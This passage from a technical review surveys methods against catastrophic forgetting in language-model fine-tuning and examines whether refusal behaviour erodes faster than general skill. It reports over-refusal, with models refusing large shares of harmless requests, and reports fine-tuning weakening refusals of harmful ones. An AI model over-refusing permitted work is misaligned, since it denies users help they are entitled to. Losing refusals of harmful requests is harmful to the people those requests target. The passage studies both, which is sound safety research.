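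Thede and colleagues found that higher ranks improved legal performance but caused more forgetting, the same trade-off as with merging. In the *CFA* experiments, the 2-billion-parameter model forgot little when trained on medical images with LoRA, but its accuracy rose only from 49.4 to 50.8 percent. The 8-billion-parameter model learned picture puzzles well with LoRA, reaching 90.5 percent, but lost 38 percent of its CountBenchQA score.

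### Restraining the weights that moved most

EWC needs extra gradient computations to find the important weights, which is awkward for a large model spread over many machines. CPO, the method that Luo and colleagues tested on MRCL, uses a cheaper sign of importance. After each task it compares the weights with their values before that task, and within each weight matrix it adds those that moved most to a protected set S. Training on the next task minimizes

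reinforcement learning loss + (λ/|S|) · Σ |θᵢ − θᵢ*|

where the sum runs over the protected weights and θᵢ* is a weight's value at the end of the previous task. Luo and colleagues prove that a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to its Fisher information, but only if a further factor, which depends on the reward and on noise in the gradients, is about equal for all weights.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it resists even the smallest changes and keeps most protected weights where they were. A squared penalty hardly resists very small changes, so thousands of them can add up. Luo and colleagues compared both versions on Qwen3-VL-4B and also tried protecting an equally large random set of weights.

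| Method | Average accuracy after all five tasks |
|---|---|
| No protection (GSPO) | 55.93 |
| Random weights, absolute penalty | 56.15 |
| Weights that moved most, squared penalty | 57.36 |
| Weights that moved most, absolute penalty (CPO) | 67.32 |

Navigation, the task that GRPO had nearly erased, ended at 73.7 percent with CPO and 15.3 percent with GRPO. CPO also raised the average on outside benchmarks from 59.5 to 64.3, but the RealWorldQA score fell from 68.2 to 49.4, almost as far as with GRPO. One likely reason is that the protected set starts out empty, so nothing limits weight changes during the first task. The set later fills with weights that the new tasks changed. A weight that matters to a pretrained ability but hardly changes during the first task stays unprotected during the second.

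### Filtering updates that undo earlier ones

A method can also scale parts of an update according to their direction. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) trained models on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics. After each stage, their method takes the weight change in each layer and keeps its strongest components as directions representing the skill just learned. In later stages, it multiplies the part of each proposed update that continues along an old direction by 1.2 and the part that goes against one by 0.2, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if an earlier stage moved the weights in the direction (1, 0) and the new update is (−0.5, 1), the filtered update is (−0.1, 1).

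Qwen3-4B scored 38.6 on instruction following after the stage that trained that skill, and 36.7 at the end of ordinary staged training. With the full CARE-RL method, it ended at 38.1. CARE-RL also includes a new reward model for chat, which accounts for about half of the improvement in the overall average. That average rose from 48.3 to 49.4 with the reward model alone, 49.5 with the filter alone and 50.7 with both. These gains are small, and they were measured with one order of stages and on models trained with LoRA.

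Zhang and colleagues also tested a stricter filter that deletes every component of an update along an old direction, whichever way the component points. The model trained with this filter forgot the least, losing an average of 0.4 points on earlier domains, compared with 0.7 for the standard filter. But its overall average was only 48.7, lower than when training used the new reward model and no filter.

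Moving further in an old direction helps only while the old skill can still improve, which the standard filter assumes. Suppose the toy model learned skill A in an earlier stage by moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and training on B now proposes to raise u alone. Half of that update continues in the old direction, so the standard filter strengthens that half, even though A is already perfect and any further increase in u + v harms it. The strict filter would remove that half and leave an update that raises u and lowers v equally, which leads to the joint solution. Most real skills can still improve, which may be why the standard filter scored better in the experiments.

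### Holding outputs steady on random text

All the methods so far restrain the weights, but a user notices only changes in the output. The *CFA* paper illustrates the difference with a small network trained first to classify clothing and then to tell odd digits from even ones. Ordinary GRPO reduced its accuracy on clothing from 88.7 to 16.7 percent, and penalties on weight changes left it at about 18 percent. Holding the network's outputs close to the old ones kept accuracy at 86.6 percent when the inputs were stored clothing images and at 86.4 percent when they were pure noise.

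CFA, short for content-free anchoring, applies this to large models. It generates 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens each, runs the original model over them once, and stores a summary of its predictions at every position. The summary is the average of the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model), weighted by the probability of each token. During training, the penalty at each position is proportional to

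‖ average embedding under the current model − average embedding under the original ‖²

The penalty is small when an update shifts probability to a word with a similar embedding. It is strongest at positions where the original model had a few likely candidates for the next token. Using the penalty adds about 11 percent to the time per training step.

A penalty on random text can protect real skills because the same weights process both. How well it protects a skill depends on how many times as sensitive the skill is to a weight change as the random text is. In the earlier example, verse was 10,000 times as sensitive as code, so a penalty on code hardly protected verse. With curated prompts, this ratio is low for the skills they cover but may be enormous for others. Random tokens aren't chosen to cover particular skills, so they are a reasonable choice when nobody knows which skill is at risk.

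The main experiments trained Qwen3-VL models on one MRCL task at a time and then tested them on ten other benchmarks. The table shows the largest drop on any of those benchmarks, relative to the original model's score. Several CPO figures are calculated from the published scores. An asterisk marks cases where CPO learned much less of the new task than the other methods did.

| Task and model size | GRPO | CPO | CFA |
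|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 2B | −40.5% | −23.0% | −3.5% |
| Navigation, 4B | −1.2% | −9.6%* | −0.1% |
| Navigation, 8B | −15.0% | −24.1% | −3.1% |
| Medical images, 2B | −31.4% | −56.4% | −0.3% |
| Medical images, 4B | −25.0% | −11.0%* | −3.6% |
| Medical images, 8B | −8.1% | −64.7% | −1.8% |
| Picture puzzles, 2B | −24.8% | −1.7%* | −9.1% |
| Picture puzzles, 4B | −25.8% | −50.5%* | −5.5% |
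| Picture puzzles, 8B | −28.5% | −44.6% | −4.4% |

The *CFA* paper reports that CPO did worse than plain GRPO on medical images and puzzles at 8 billion parameters, and by these scores it also did worse on navigation. But this was a poor test of CPO, which Luo and colleagues designed for a sequence of tasks. Each run had only one task, so *CFA* divided it into three segments and treated each as a task. CPO then protected the weights that the new task had changed most, and tied them to their values at the end of the previous segment rather than their original values. The results therefore don't contradict CPO's success at preserving earlier MRCL tasks.

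EWC failed badly in one case, when the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical images. The model's score on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, fell from 64.4 to 3.8. *CFA* attributes the failure to the Fisher information, which EWC computes at the old weights and never updates. The paper estimates that training leaves the region where this information is accurate within about 120 of the 600 steps.

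CFA helped text-only models much less, because reinforcement learning had damaged them less. Across four such models, the largest drop on any benchmark was 7.2 percent, and CFA reduced it to 1.7 percent. With SFT, the paper reports that CFA cut the worst loss from 78.8 to 9.1 percent, but the figures in its table imply a loss of 18.9 percent on CountBenchQA.

### The worst benchmark and the average

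A model's worst benchmark result is a better warning of a lost skill than its average result. Training the smallest model on navigation with GRPO raised the average of the ten benchmarks by 0.4 percent but lowered the CountBenchQA score by 40.5 percent. Of the 68 runs in the *CFA* study that learned their task well enough to compare, 20 had an average change better than −5 percent but lost more than 20 percent on at least one benchmark.

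The worst of ten scores also tends to overstate losses. If training had changed nothing and each measured change had a standard error of 4 percent, the worst of ten would still average about −6 percent. CFA's −3.5 percent is therefore no evidence of a real loss, but −40.5 percent is clearly too large to be noise. Adding benchmarks tends to lower the minimum, so comparisons are fair only on the same set. A developer can check a suspicious result by retesting that skill on new items.

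A benchmark suite can also miss a model's largest loss. On six further tests, the CFA model from the navigation run lost 7.4 percent at recognizing text in images, twice its largest loss on the original ten. With curated anchors, which included documents, the loss in text recognition was only 0.9 percent.

### Whether any method escapes the trade-off

Changing α, the rank of an adapter or the strength of a penalty mostly trades new skill for old. A better method loses less of the old skill for the same gain in the new one. In the 2-billion-parameter navigation run, CFA reached 87.0 percent on the new task and forgot less than GSPO, the algorithm it builds on, which reached 78.7 percent.

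The better methods also involve a choice between learning the new task and keeping earlier skills. A variant that used a KL penalty on the same random text reached 91.9 percent on navigation, but its worst loss was 5.8 percent instead of 3.5. That difference is small enough to be noise. Adding CFA to SFT on medical images lowered accuracy on the new task from 95.1 to 92.5 percent.

How well a method can protect an old skill depends on why the skill suffers. If one set of weights can serve both skills, as in the toy model, a good restraint can prevent the loss with little downside. A direct conflict between the skills is harder to handle. In *CFA*, a text model's score on GSM8K fell from 25.5 to 13.8 after training on arithmetic in which the operators had new meanings. The new task rewarded the model for reading familiar symbols differently, and random text doesn't show when the old meaning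 should still apply, so preventing that loss takes examples of ordinary arithmetic.

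## Whether safety behavior is lost more readily than general skill

Refusing a harmful request may also conflict with later training, most of which rewards a model for answering. Researchers have often described safety behavior as especially fragile for this reason. A precise, testable version of the claim is that a model loses a larger share of its safety behavior than of its general skills when later training covers neither.

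Safety behavior here means refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so assessing it takes two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its refusals. Later studies found the same effect with other data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on grade-school math, sentiment classification or code. Attack success rose, and the researchers treat this loss of safety as ordinary catastrophic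 forgetting. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports that fine-tuning on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, raised attack success from 2.1 to 12.7 percent for a Qwen2.5 model and from 3.2 to 9.8 percent for a Llama 3.1 model.

These results show that safety behavior erodes, but not that it erodes faster than other skills. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured both safety and how much the models forgot other tasks. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B assistants on three harmless TRACE tasks in a row: Python code, summaries of German news and science questions. They tried all six orders and tested each model on 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

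Every training order made both models less safe. On average, attack success rose from 52.1 to 68.7 percent for Mistral and from 5.8 to 33.5 percent for Llama. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent depending on the order. When science questions came first, Llama's rate rose only to 10.4 percent after that stage, but when they came last, its final rate averaged 47.7 percent. Training on three batches of code alone also raised attack success, by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, so the damage didn't require a variety of tasks.

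Meanwhile, the models lost at most 2.3 points on average on the tasks they had just learned. This is weaker support for the claim than it appears, because the safety and task scores are on different scales. Even the two models' safety losses are hard to rank. Llama lost more points than Mistral, 27.7 against 16.6, but Mistral lost a larger share of its safe responses. Its rate of safe responses started at 47.9 percent and fell by 35 percent of that value, while Llama's started at 94.2 percent and fell by 29 percent.

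The task scores combine word overlap for summaries, edit similarity for code and accuracy for science questions. Typical final scores were around 23, 53 and 90, so a drop of 2.3 points is roughly 4 percent of the average score, and safety still fell by a far larger percentage.

The bigger problem is that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test older skills such as mathematics. The models had learned the tasks they did test only one or two stages earlier, from 5,000 examples each. Older skills can decline much more. In the original TRACE experiments, the smaller Llama 2-Chat model lost 87 percent of its GSM8K score, while its safety hardly changed.

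### A greater willingness to answer

The fine-tuned models also refused fewer harmless requests. OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest both contain harmless requests that look harmful. The table shows averages over the six orders, in percent.

| | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 52.1 | 68.7 | 5.8 | 33.5 |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | 13.0 | 4.0 | 72.4 | 12.3 |
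| Over-refusal, XSTest | 4.8 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Before fine-tuning, Llama refused nearly three quarters of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Afterward it refused 12.3 percent, which a user who wanted those answers would consider a big improvement.

A model could become less safe by getting worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or by becoming more willing to answer everything. Comparing odds helps to distinguish the two. Llama's odds of responding safely to a harmful request fell about 8-fold, from 16.2 to 2.0. Its odds of refusing a harmless request from OR-Bench-Hard fell about 19-fold, from 2.62 to 0.14. By this measure, the model became more willing to answer in general and slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

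The XSTest results for Llama point the other way. The odds of refusing XSTest's requests fell only by a factor of about 1.2, so by this measure the model's refusals became less selective. The odds are also a rough guide, because a useless answer to a harmful request counts as safe even though it isn't a refusal. Still, attack success on its own clearly exaggerates how much of its judgment the model lost.

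### Training in both orders

The closest thing to a fair test is Meta's *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), in which Ung, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a general task, one after the other, in both orders. Each dataset had 2,261 examples. The safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements (ToxiGen), answering questions without social bias (BBQ) and responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). The general tasks were school science (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions.

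In all nine pairs of a safety task and a general task, the model lost more points on the task it learned first when that was the safety task. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 points for general tasks.

Differences in starting accuracy complicate this result. After training on the first task alone, the models scored 91 to 98 percent on the safety tasks but only about 61 percent on CommonsenseQA 2.0, where guessing gives 50 percent, so they could lose only about 11 points there before reaching the level of guessing. For four of the pairs, the table shows the points lost and the share of the model's above-guessing accuracy that this loss represents. BBQ questions have three options, so guessing gives about 33 percent.

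| Safety task and general task | Points lost, safety | Points lost, general | Share lost, safety | Share lost, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.1 | 9.3 | 92% | 84% |
| BBQ, CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 21% | 67% |
| BBQ, CommonsenseQA | 46.9 | 16.9 | 72% | 34% |
| BBQ, ARC | 43.5 | 1.0 | 67% | 2% |

Adjusting for starting levels nearly eliminates the fourfold gap in points between ToxiGen and CommonsenseQA 2.0, and it reverses the ranking of BBQ and CommonsenseQA 2.0. But in the last two pairs, performance on the safety task still fell much more, so starting levels can't explain the whole difference.

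Ung and colleagues suggest that training on safety tasks ends in a sharper minimum, where the loss rises steeply when the weights change. They estimated the maximum curvature of the loss after training on the first task and found it much higher for the safety tasks ToxiGen and BBQ than for the general tasks. Curvature accounted for 85 percent of the variation in later forgetting, although the study had only six tasks. Not all safety tasks were fragile, since SaFeRDialogues had lower curvature and models lost only 0.8 to 4.4 points on it.

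None of the three safety tasks requires the model to refuse anything. The general tasks also draw on knowledge from pretraining, whereas the model had to learn from a small dataset how to label statements as toxic in a fixed format. The experiment may therefore have compared newly learned habits with older knowledge as much as it compared safety with general skill.

The losses were also uneven within a task. After the model was trained on ToxiGen and then on CommonsenseQA 2.0, its accuracy on statements about one demographic group fell 10 points more than its overall accuracy.

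### Why refusals might be fragile

Whether a model refuses a request usually depends on the first few words of its response. A model that begins with "I can't help with that" will normally go on to refuse, but the same model will normally keep answering once it has started to. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) attribute the fragility of safety training to this dependence on the opening tokens, whose probabilities later training can easily change.

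Harmless data would shift the probabilities of these tokens in a consistent direction, because nearly every example begins with an answer, whatever its subject. This would explain why over-refusal fell along with safety, and how a small change in one place can have a large effect. For example, if a model opens with a refusal 94 percent of the time and training lowers the log-odds of that opening by 2.1, the rate falls to about 66 percent.

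Some general skills also depend on the opening tokens of a response. Mathematical performance on TRACE may have collapsed for much the same reason that models stopped refusing, since a model that has learned to start its answer with a bare number skips the intermediate steps.

Another explanation is that safety training uses far less text than pretraining, so it has a much weaker effect on the model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* relies on an idea called elasticity, which is that a fine-tuned model tends to drift back toward its pretrained behavior. In the Dolly experiment, the training examples that weakened refusals most also left the Qwen model closer to its pretrained version, with a KL divergence from that version of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for examples with moderate gradients. The examples that weakened refusals most were often short-answer tasks,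 whose terse answers differ from an assistant's usual style.

Elasticity would affect everything the model learned in post-training, including tone, formatting and instruction following. These behaviors should therefore fade faster than knowledge from pretraining. The CapTrack results fit this prediction, since SFT changed answer length and formatting far more than knowledge. On this account, refusals are fragile because the model learned them recently, not because they concern safety.

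The third explanation is that later rewards, such as those for correct mathematics, never test refusals. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analyze when such a reward should leave safety alone. They group the possible responses to a prompt into kinds, each with a chance g of earning the reward and a chance s of being safe. In the ideal solution with a KL penalty of strength β, the change in average safety is

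change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w], with w = e^(g/β)

where the covariance and the mean are taken over the starting model's responses. If earning the reward and being safe are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

Suppose half the responses to a prompt earn the reward, and 60 percent of these are safe, compared with 80 percent of the rest. The starting model therefore responds safely 70 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, training makes the rewarded responses 7.4 times as likely as the rest, and the safe share falls to about 62 percent.

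If no response to a harmful request earns a reward, g is the same for every response, and the formula predicts no change. But the formula assumes that the KL penalty applies to every prompt. Actual training computes it only on current prompts, so only tests can establish whether mathematics training weakens refusals.

### Safety after reasoning training

Cho and colleagues tested models on five sets of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points on average, while SFT on reasoning raised it by 24.8 points. They used several released models as well as their own, so the reinforcement learning and SFT models did not start from the same checkpoints.

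The favorable average for reinforcement learning comes partly from models that were unsafe to begin with. On the largest set, with 1,000 requests, the share of harmful responses fell from 62.6 to 38.0 percent for one model specialized for mathematics. For an ordinary 32-billion-parameter assistant, it rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent, an increase too large to be chance, though the assistant's results on the four smaller sets hardly changed. Reinforcement learning clearly did less damage than SFT, but Cho and colleagues go too far in saying that it avoids the trade-off altogether.

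One of the SFT models, s1.1-32B, provides the best evidence that safety can be lost much faster than general skill. On the same 1,000 requests, its harmful responses rose from 9.9 to 50.3 percent, so it lost about 45 percent of its safe responses. Harmon and colleagues found that the same model forgot only about 5 percent of what it had known across 12 public benchmarks. However, its SFT data consisted of worked reasoning problems, which exercise many of the skills in those benchmarks but give no practice in refusing, so the comparison does not control for what the training data covered.

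Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with the assistants they were trained from. Average toxicity scores on neutral prompts rose from 17.7 to 41.9 percent with SFT and to 31.4 percent with GRPO. They note that reinforcement learning can change this behavior when the reward does not protect it. Results varied by type of safety. SFT models leaked slightly less private information under one kind of attack but were worse at avoiding stereotypes under another.

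These SFT models also refused far more harmless questions. They refused 82.7 percent of short moral judgments, compared with 0.5 percent before, and about three quarters of questions about news from 2023. In the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, over-refusal fell instead. A general increase in willingness to answer therefore can't explain the change in these SFT models. They also answered almost none of the news questions correctly, so the damage reached well beyond safety.

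In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tracked safety across successive training stages by testing saved checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary assistant branch (Instruct) and a reasoning branch (Think). The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on two benchmarks.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
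|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 |

DPO came between SFT and reinforcement learning, and it raised the unsafe rate in both branches. On AILuminate, the Instruct model's unsafe rate doubled after SFT, but the model kept 84 percent of the improvement that SFT had brought. This regression is much milder than the losses in most fine-tuning experiments.

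The Think models were less safe than the Instruct models at both stages. Latif and colleagues caution that the branches used different data and objectives, so training on reasoning isn't necessarily the cause. They also tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, unsafe answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 points in models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, though the rise for the largest was not statistically significant. Both modes use the same weights, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Some of the apparent safety loss in reasoning models may therefore come from how they answer rather than from what training erased.

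### When general skills suffer more

In other cases, refusals held up better than general skills. Thede and colleagues found that after DPO on legal data, refusal of unsafe requests fell from its starting level by 1.1 percent in Qwen models and 7.1 percent in Llama models. Robustness across languages fell by about 9 percent in some models. DPO generally did less harm than SFT, so refusals may not hold up better than general skills after SFT.

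The four-task sequence in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* also does not support the claim that safety behavior is lost more readily than general skill. The Qwen3 model ended with an attack success rate of 16.6 percent, so the rate can't have risen by more than 16.6 points. That is less than the 18.5 points by which scores on earlier tasks fell on average.

Llama 2-Chat is an even clearer counterexample. Its safety scores rose over the same rounds in which it became worse at rhyming. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used the safety reward in every round, but most likely had no reward specifically for rhyming.

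If models lose whatever the latest training leaves out, safety training after reasoning training should weaken reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT on safety data made s1.1-7B safer but worse at reasoning. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), SFT on a safety dataset lowered a model's GPQA score from 49.24 to 47.54, while the score was 49.68 after reinforcement learning for safety. A drop of 1.7 points on a test with a few hundred questions could be noise, and it is much smaller than the safety losses after reasoning SFT. So each kind of training can weaken what the other taught, but these results don't show that the two effects are equally strong.

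### What a fair comparison needs

Whether later training covers a behavior explains more of this evidence than anything special about safety. This explanation fits Llama 2's rising safety scores, the damage safety training does to reasoning, and the large losses in general skills that narrow data leave out. Refusals may still fade faster than other behaviors that later training leaves out, because they depend on the first few tokens of a response and most later training rewards compliance.

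A test of whether safety behavior is lost more readily than general skill has to account for starting levels. Suppose one model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and another refuses 70 percent, and further training lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2 in both. The first model's refusal rate falls 11 points to 87 percent, while the second's falls 46 points to 24 percent. The same problem arises when comparing a skill at 98 percent with one at 70 percent. Researchers should report the change in log-odds as well as the share of the original behavior that was lost, and correct for guessing on tests with fixed answer options.

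The general skill should also be a habit taught in the same stage of post-training, with as many examples as the refusals. Asking the user for a missing detail before answering would work well because, like a refusal, it shows in the first few words and takes the place of an immediate answer. School science would be a poor choice, since the model learned most of it in pretraining.

The researcher could then fine-tune some copies of the model on data with neither habit and others on data with equal amounts of both. If refusals fade faster than requests for missing details in the first group, a difference in how much the data cover each habit can't be the reason. If both habits fade equally in the first group and survive equally in the second, the loss of refusals needs no special explanation. The researcher should also measure how often each copy refuses harmless requests.

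## Replaying safety examples in later training

If a model refuses less often because later training data leave out refusals, a developer can store a few hundred safety prompts and mix them into every later stage. Meta similarly replayed old samples to restore Llama 2's ability to rhyme. But a model that learns to refuse more may also refuse requests it should answer.

### Two signals from one stored prompt

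A stored prompt can train the model in two ways. The developer can supply a safe answer and train the model to reproduce it, which is ordinary SFT. Alternatively, the developer can record what the original model predicted at each position of that answer and train the new model to match it. The record consists of logits, the scores a model gives to all tokens before converting them into probabilities. In October 2026, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado put both signals into one loss:

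loss = task loss + β · (SFT loss on supplied answers) + α · (mean squared difference from the original logits)

The task loss trains the model on the new task but does nothing to preserve earlier skills. The β term keeps the model refusing the stored harmful requests and answering the stored harmless ones, regardless of how the original model would have responded. The α term keeps the model's token probabilities close to the original model's, including where the original was uncertain.

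The two signals differ even on prompts that the original model handles well. Suppose the original model opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal 70 percent of the time, and training on a new task has lowered this to 40 percent. Both terms raise the probability until it reaches 70 percent, which is the matching term's target. Above that, SFT keeps pushing the probability toward 100 percent while the matching term pulls it back toward 70, so training with both terms settles somewhere between the two.

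### What each signal does on its own

To separate the effects, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated their sequences of code, German summaries and science questions with each signal alone, with both and with neither. They stored 350 harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 harmless requests, worded like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers. They added all 500 to the 5,000 task examples at every stage. The table shows the results in percent, averaged over three task orders.

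| Model and training | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 |
| Output matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Tasks only | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Supplied answers | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
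| Output matching | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Replaying safety examples with supplied answers made Mistral much safer than it had ever been, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, five times as many as before. Output matching prevented the loss of safety and otherwise left the model roughly unchanged.

With supplied answers, Mistral learned to refuse somewhat selectively. Its odds of responding safely to a harmful request rose about 100-fold, while its odds of refusing a harmless one from OR-Bench-Hard rose about 13-fold. The first figure is rough, since 1.0 percent of 240 requests is only two or three responses. When output matching was added, the increases were about 14-fold and 10-fold, so Mistral lost much of its selectivity, and its over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell by only 6 points. Llama benefited more, because its over-refusal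 on XSTest fell from 24.9 to 10.5 percent while attack success hardly changed.

A developer who tracked only scores on the three tasks could not tell a model that refuses 4 percent of hard harmless requests from one that refuses 66 percent. Mistral's final code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training, and its other task scores were also similar. Requests to complete code or summarize the news don't look harmful, so even a model that refuses too often rarely refuses them.

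The replay runs also used different batches and about 10 percent more updates than ordinary fine-tuning. To test whether these differences mattered, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran the same procedure with both replay terms set to zero, which changed average attack success by at most 3.3 points. The difference between supplied answers and output matching also held across three random seeds. With Gemma 2 9B, tested in only one task order, attack success was 1.2 percent after supplied answers and 2.1 percent after output matching, the same as the original model's rate. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 79.0 percent in the original model to 91.6 percent with supplied answers and 82.4 percent with output matching.

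### Copying a model's faults

Output matching can only be as good as the model it copies. When used for replay, it preserved Mistral's willingness to comply with harmful requests and Llama's habit of refusing harmless ones. Training Llama on the tasks alone would have removed most of that over-refusal.

This happened even though the stored prompts contained no examples of the faults. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The likely explanation is that the model uses the same weights for different prompts, so when supplied answers keep raising the probability of refusal on the stored prompts, they also raise it on similar prompts that the original model got wrong. Matching stops raising that probability once the model is as likely to refuse as it was before, so it doesn't produce the same improvement on similar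 prompts.

The same method looks much more effective when the original model is safer. Alssum and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, before fine-tuning it on grade-school math. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 66.0 percent of the time without replay and 0.5 percent with output matching. The tests differ from those used on Mistral, but the main reason for the better result is probably that the teacher had just learned to refuse harmful requests.

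Replay examples that a model writes itself can reproduce its faults. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had models write safety prompts and answer them, for use when the original safety data are unavailable. These examples made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data. Llama 3 gave harmful responses 6.28 percent of the time after fine-tuning without replay, and 5.91 percent with its own unedited answers. Dropping answers that a guard model (an automatic safety classifier) flagged as unsafe lowered the rate to 4.99 percent. Rewriting the flagged answers as refusals lowered it to 0.58 percent.

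In one of the flagged answers, Llama 3 had agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, a request that many people would consider harmless. Rewriting such answers as refusals risks teaching the model to refuse similar requests from novelists. Fang and colleagues measured harmful responses and task accuracy, so their results don't show how much over-refusal the rewriting caused.

Output matching also preserves more of the model's internals, but this is a poor sign of safety. Earlier research had traced refusals largely to one direction in a model's activations. In Mistral, that direction barely changed under output matching (a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original) and changed much more under supplied answers (0.718), although supplied answers made the model far safer. In Llama, deleting the direction removed 71 percent of refusals after output matching but only 6 percent after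 supplied answers. Supplied answers may have taught Llama to refuse through a different mechanism, though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that the method used to extract the direction may have missed one in a different layer.

### Which examples to store

When later training replays only a few hundred safety examples, the choice of examples should matter. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, sorted safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. In a trial with 50 examples of each kind, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Their best-performing methods use only these refusals and spread them across categories of harm, such as theft or hate speech.

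In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 50 to 1,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, attack success on a set of jailbreak prompts was about 58 percent. With 150 examples, it was 27.4 percent when the examples were chosen at random and 20.4 percent when they were chosen evenly across categories. Interpolation between the results suggests that about 200 random examples would match the 150 balanced ones, so balancing the categories reduced the data needed by roughly a quarter. With 1,000 examples, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point.

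The paper's abstract reports a 41 percent reduction in harmfulness from 0.05 percent additional data, but the matching result in its tables used 100 examples, which is 0.5 percent. The main experiments appear to start from the pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training to forget, so they measure how efficiently the examples teach refusal more than how well the examples preserve it. The same selection method also performed better in smaller trials with models already trained as assistants, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

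Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, independently tested this method with one safety example for every 100 task examples. They fine-tuned three assistants on seven tasks and drew the safety examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table shows the average attack success rate in percent.

| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
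| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, refusals spread over categories | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, refusals spread over categories | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Replaying random examples from BeaverTails did far more harm than good, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute to noisy data. Even carefully selected BeaverTails examples left Llama and Mistral less safe than random examples from Aegis did. A developer should therefore check the quality of a dataset before refining how examples are selected from it.

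DataRx, their own method, selects examples that teach the model something it lacks. It has the model answer each harmful request, then uses the model's activations to measure how much more strongly the reference answer signals refusal than the model's own answer does. It trains the model on the examples with the largest gaps. A request that the model already refuses scores low, because training on it mostly repeats what the model already does. The same experiments give more evidence against copying the old model. When each model rewrote the Aegis answers in its own words, attack success was higher than with the original answers for all three models (12.2 percent instead of 7.5 percent for Llama).

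Replaying more safety data doesn't always help. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on math, raising the share of replayed safety examples from 10 to 30 percent of the training data increased the model's rate of harmful responses on one test from 0.86 to 8.07 percent. They suspect that so much synthetic data adds noise.

### Filtering the task data instead

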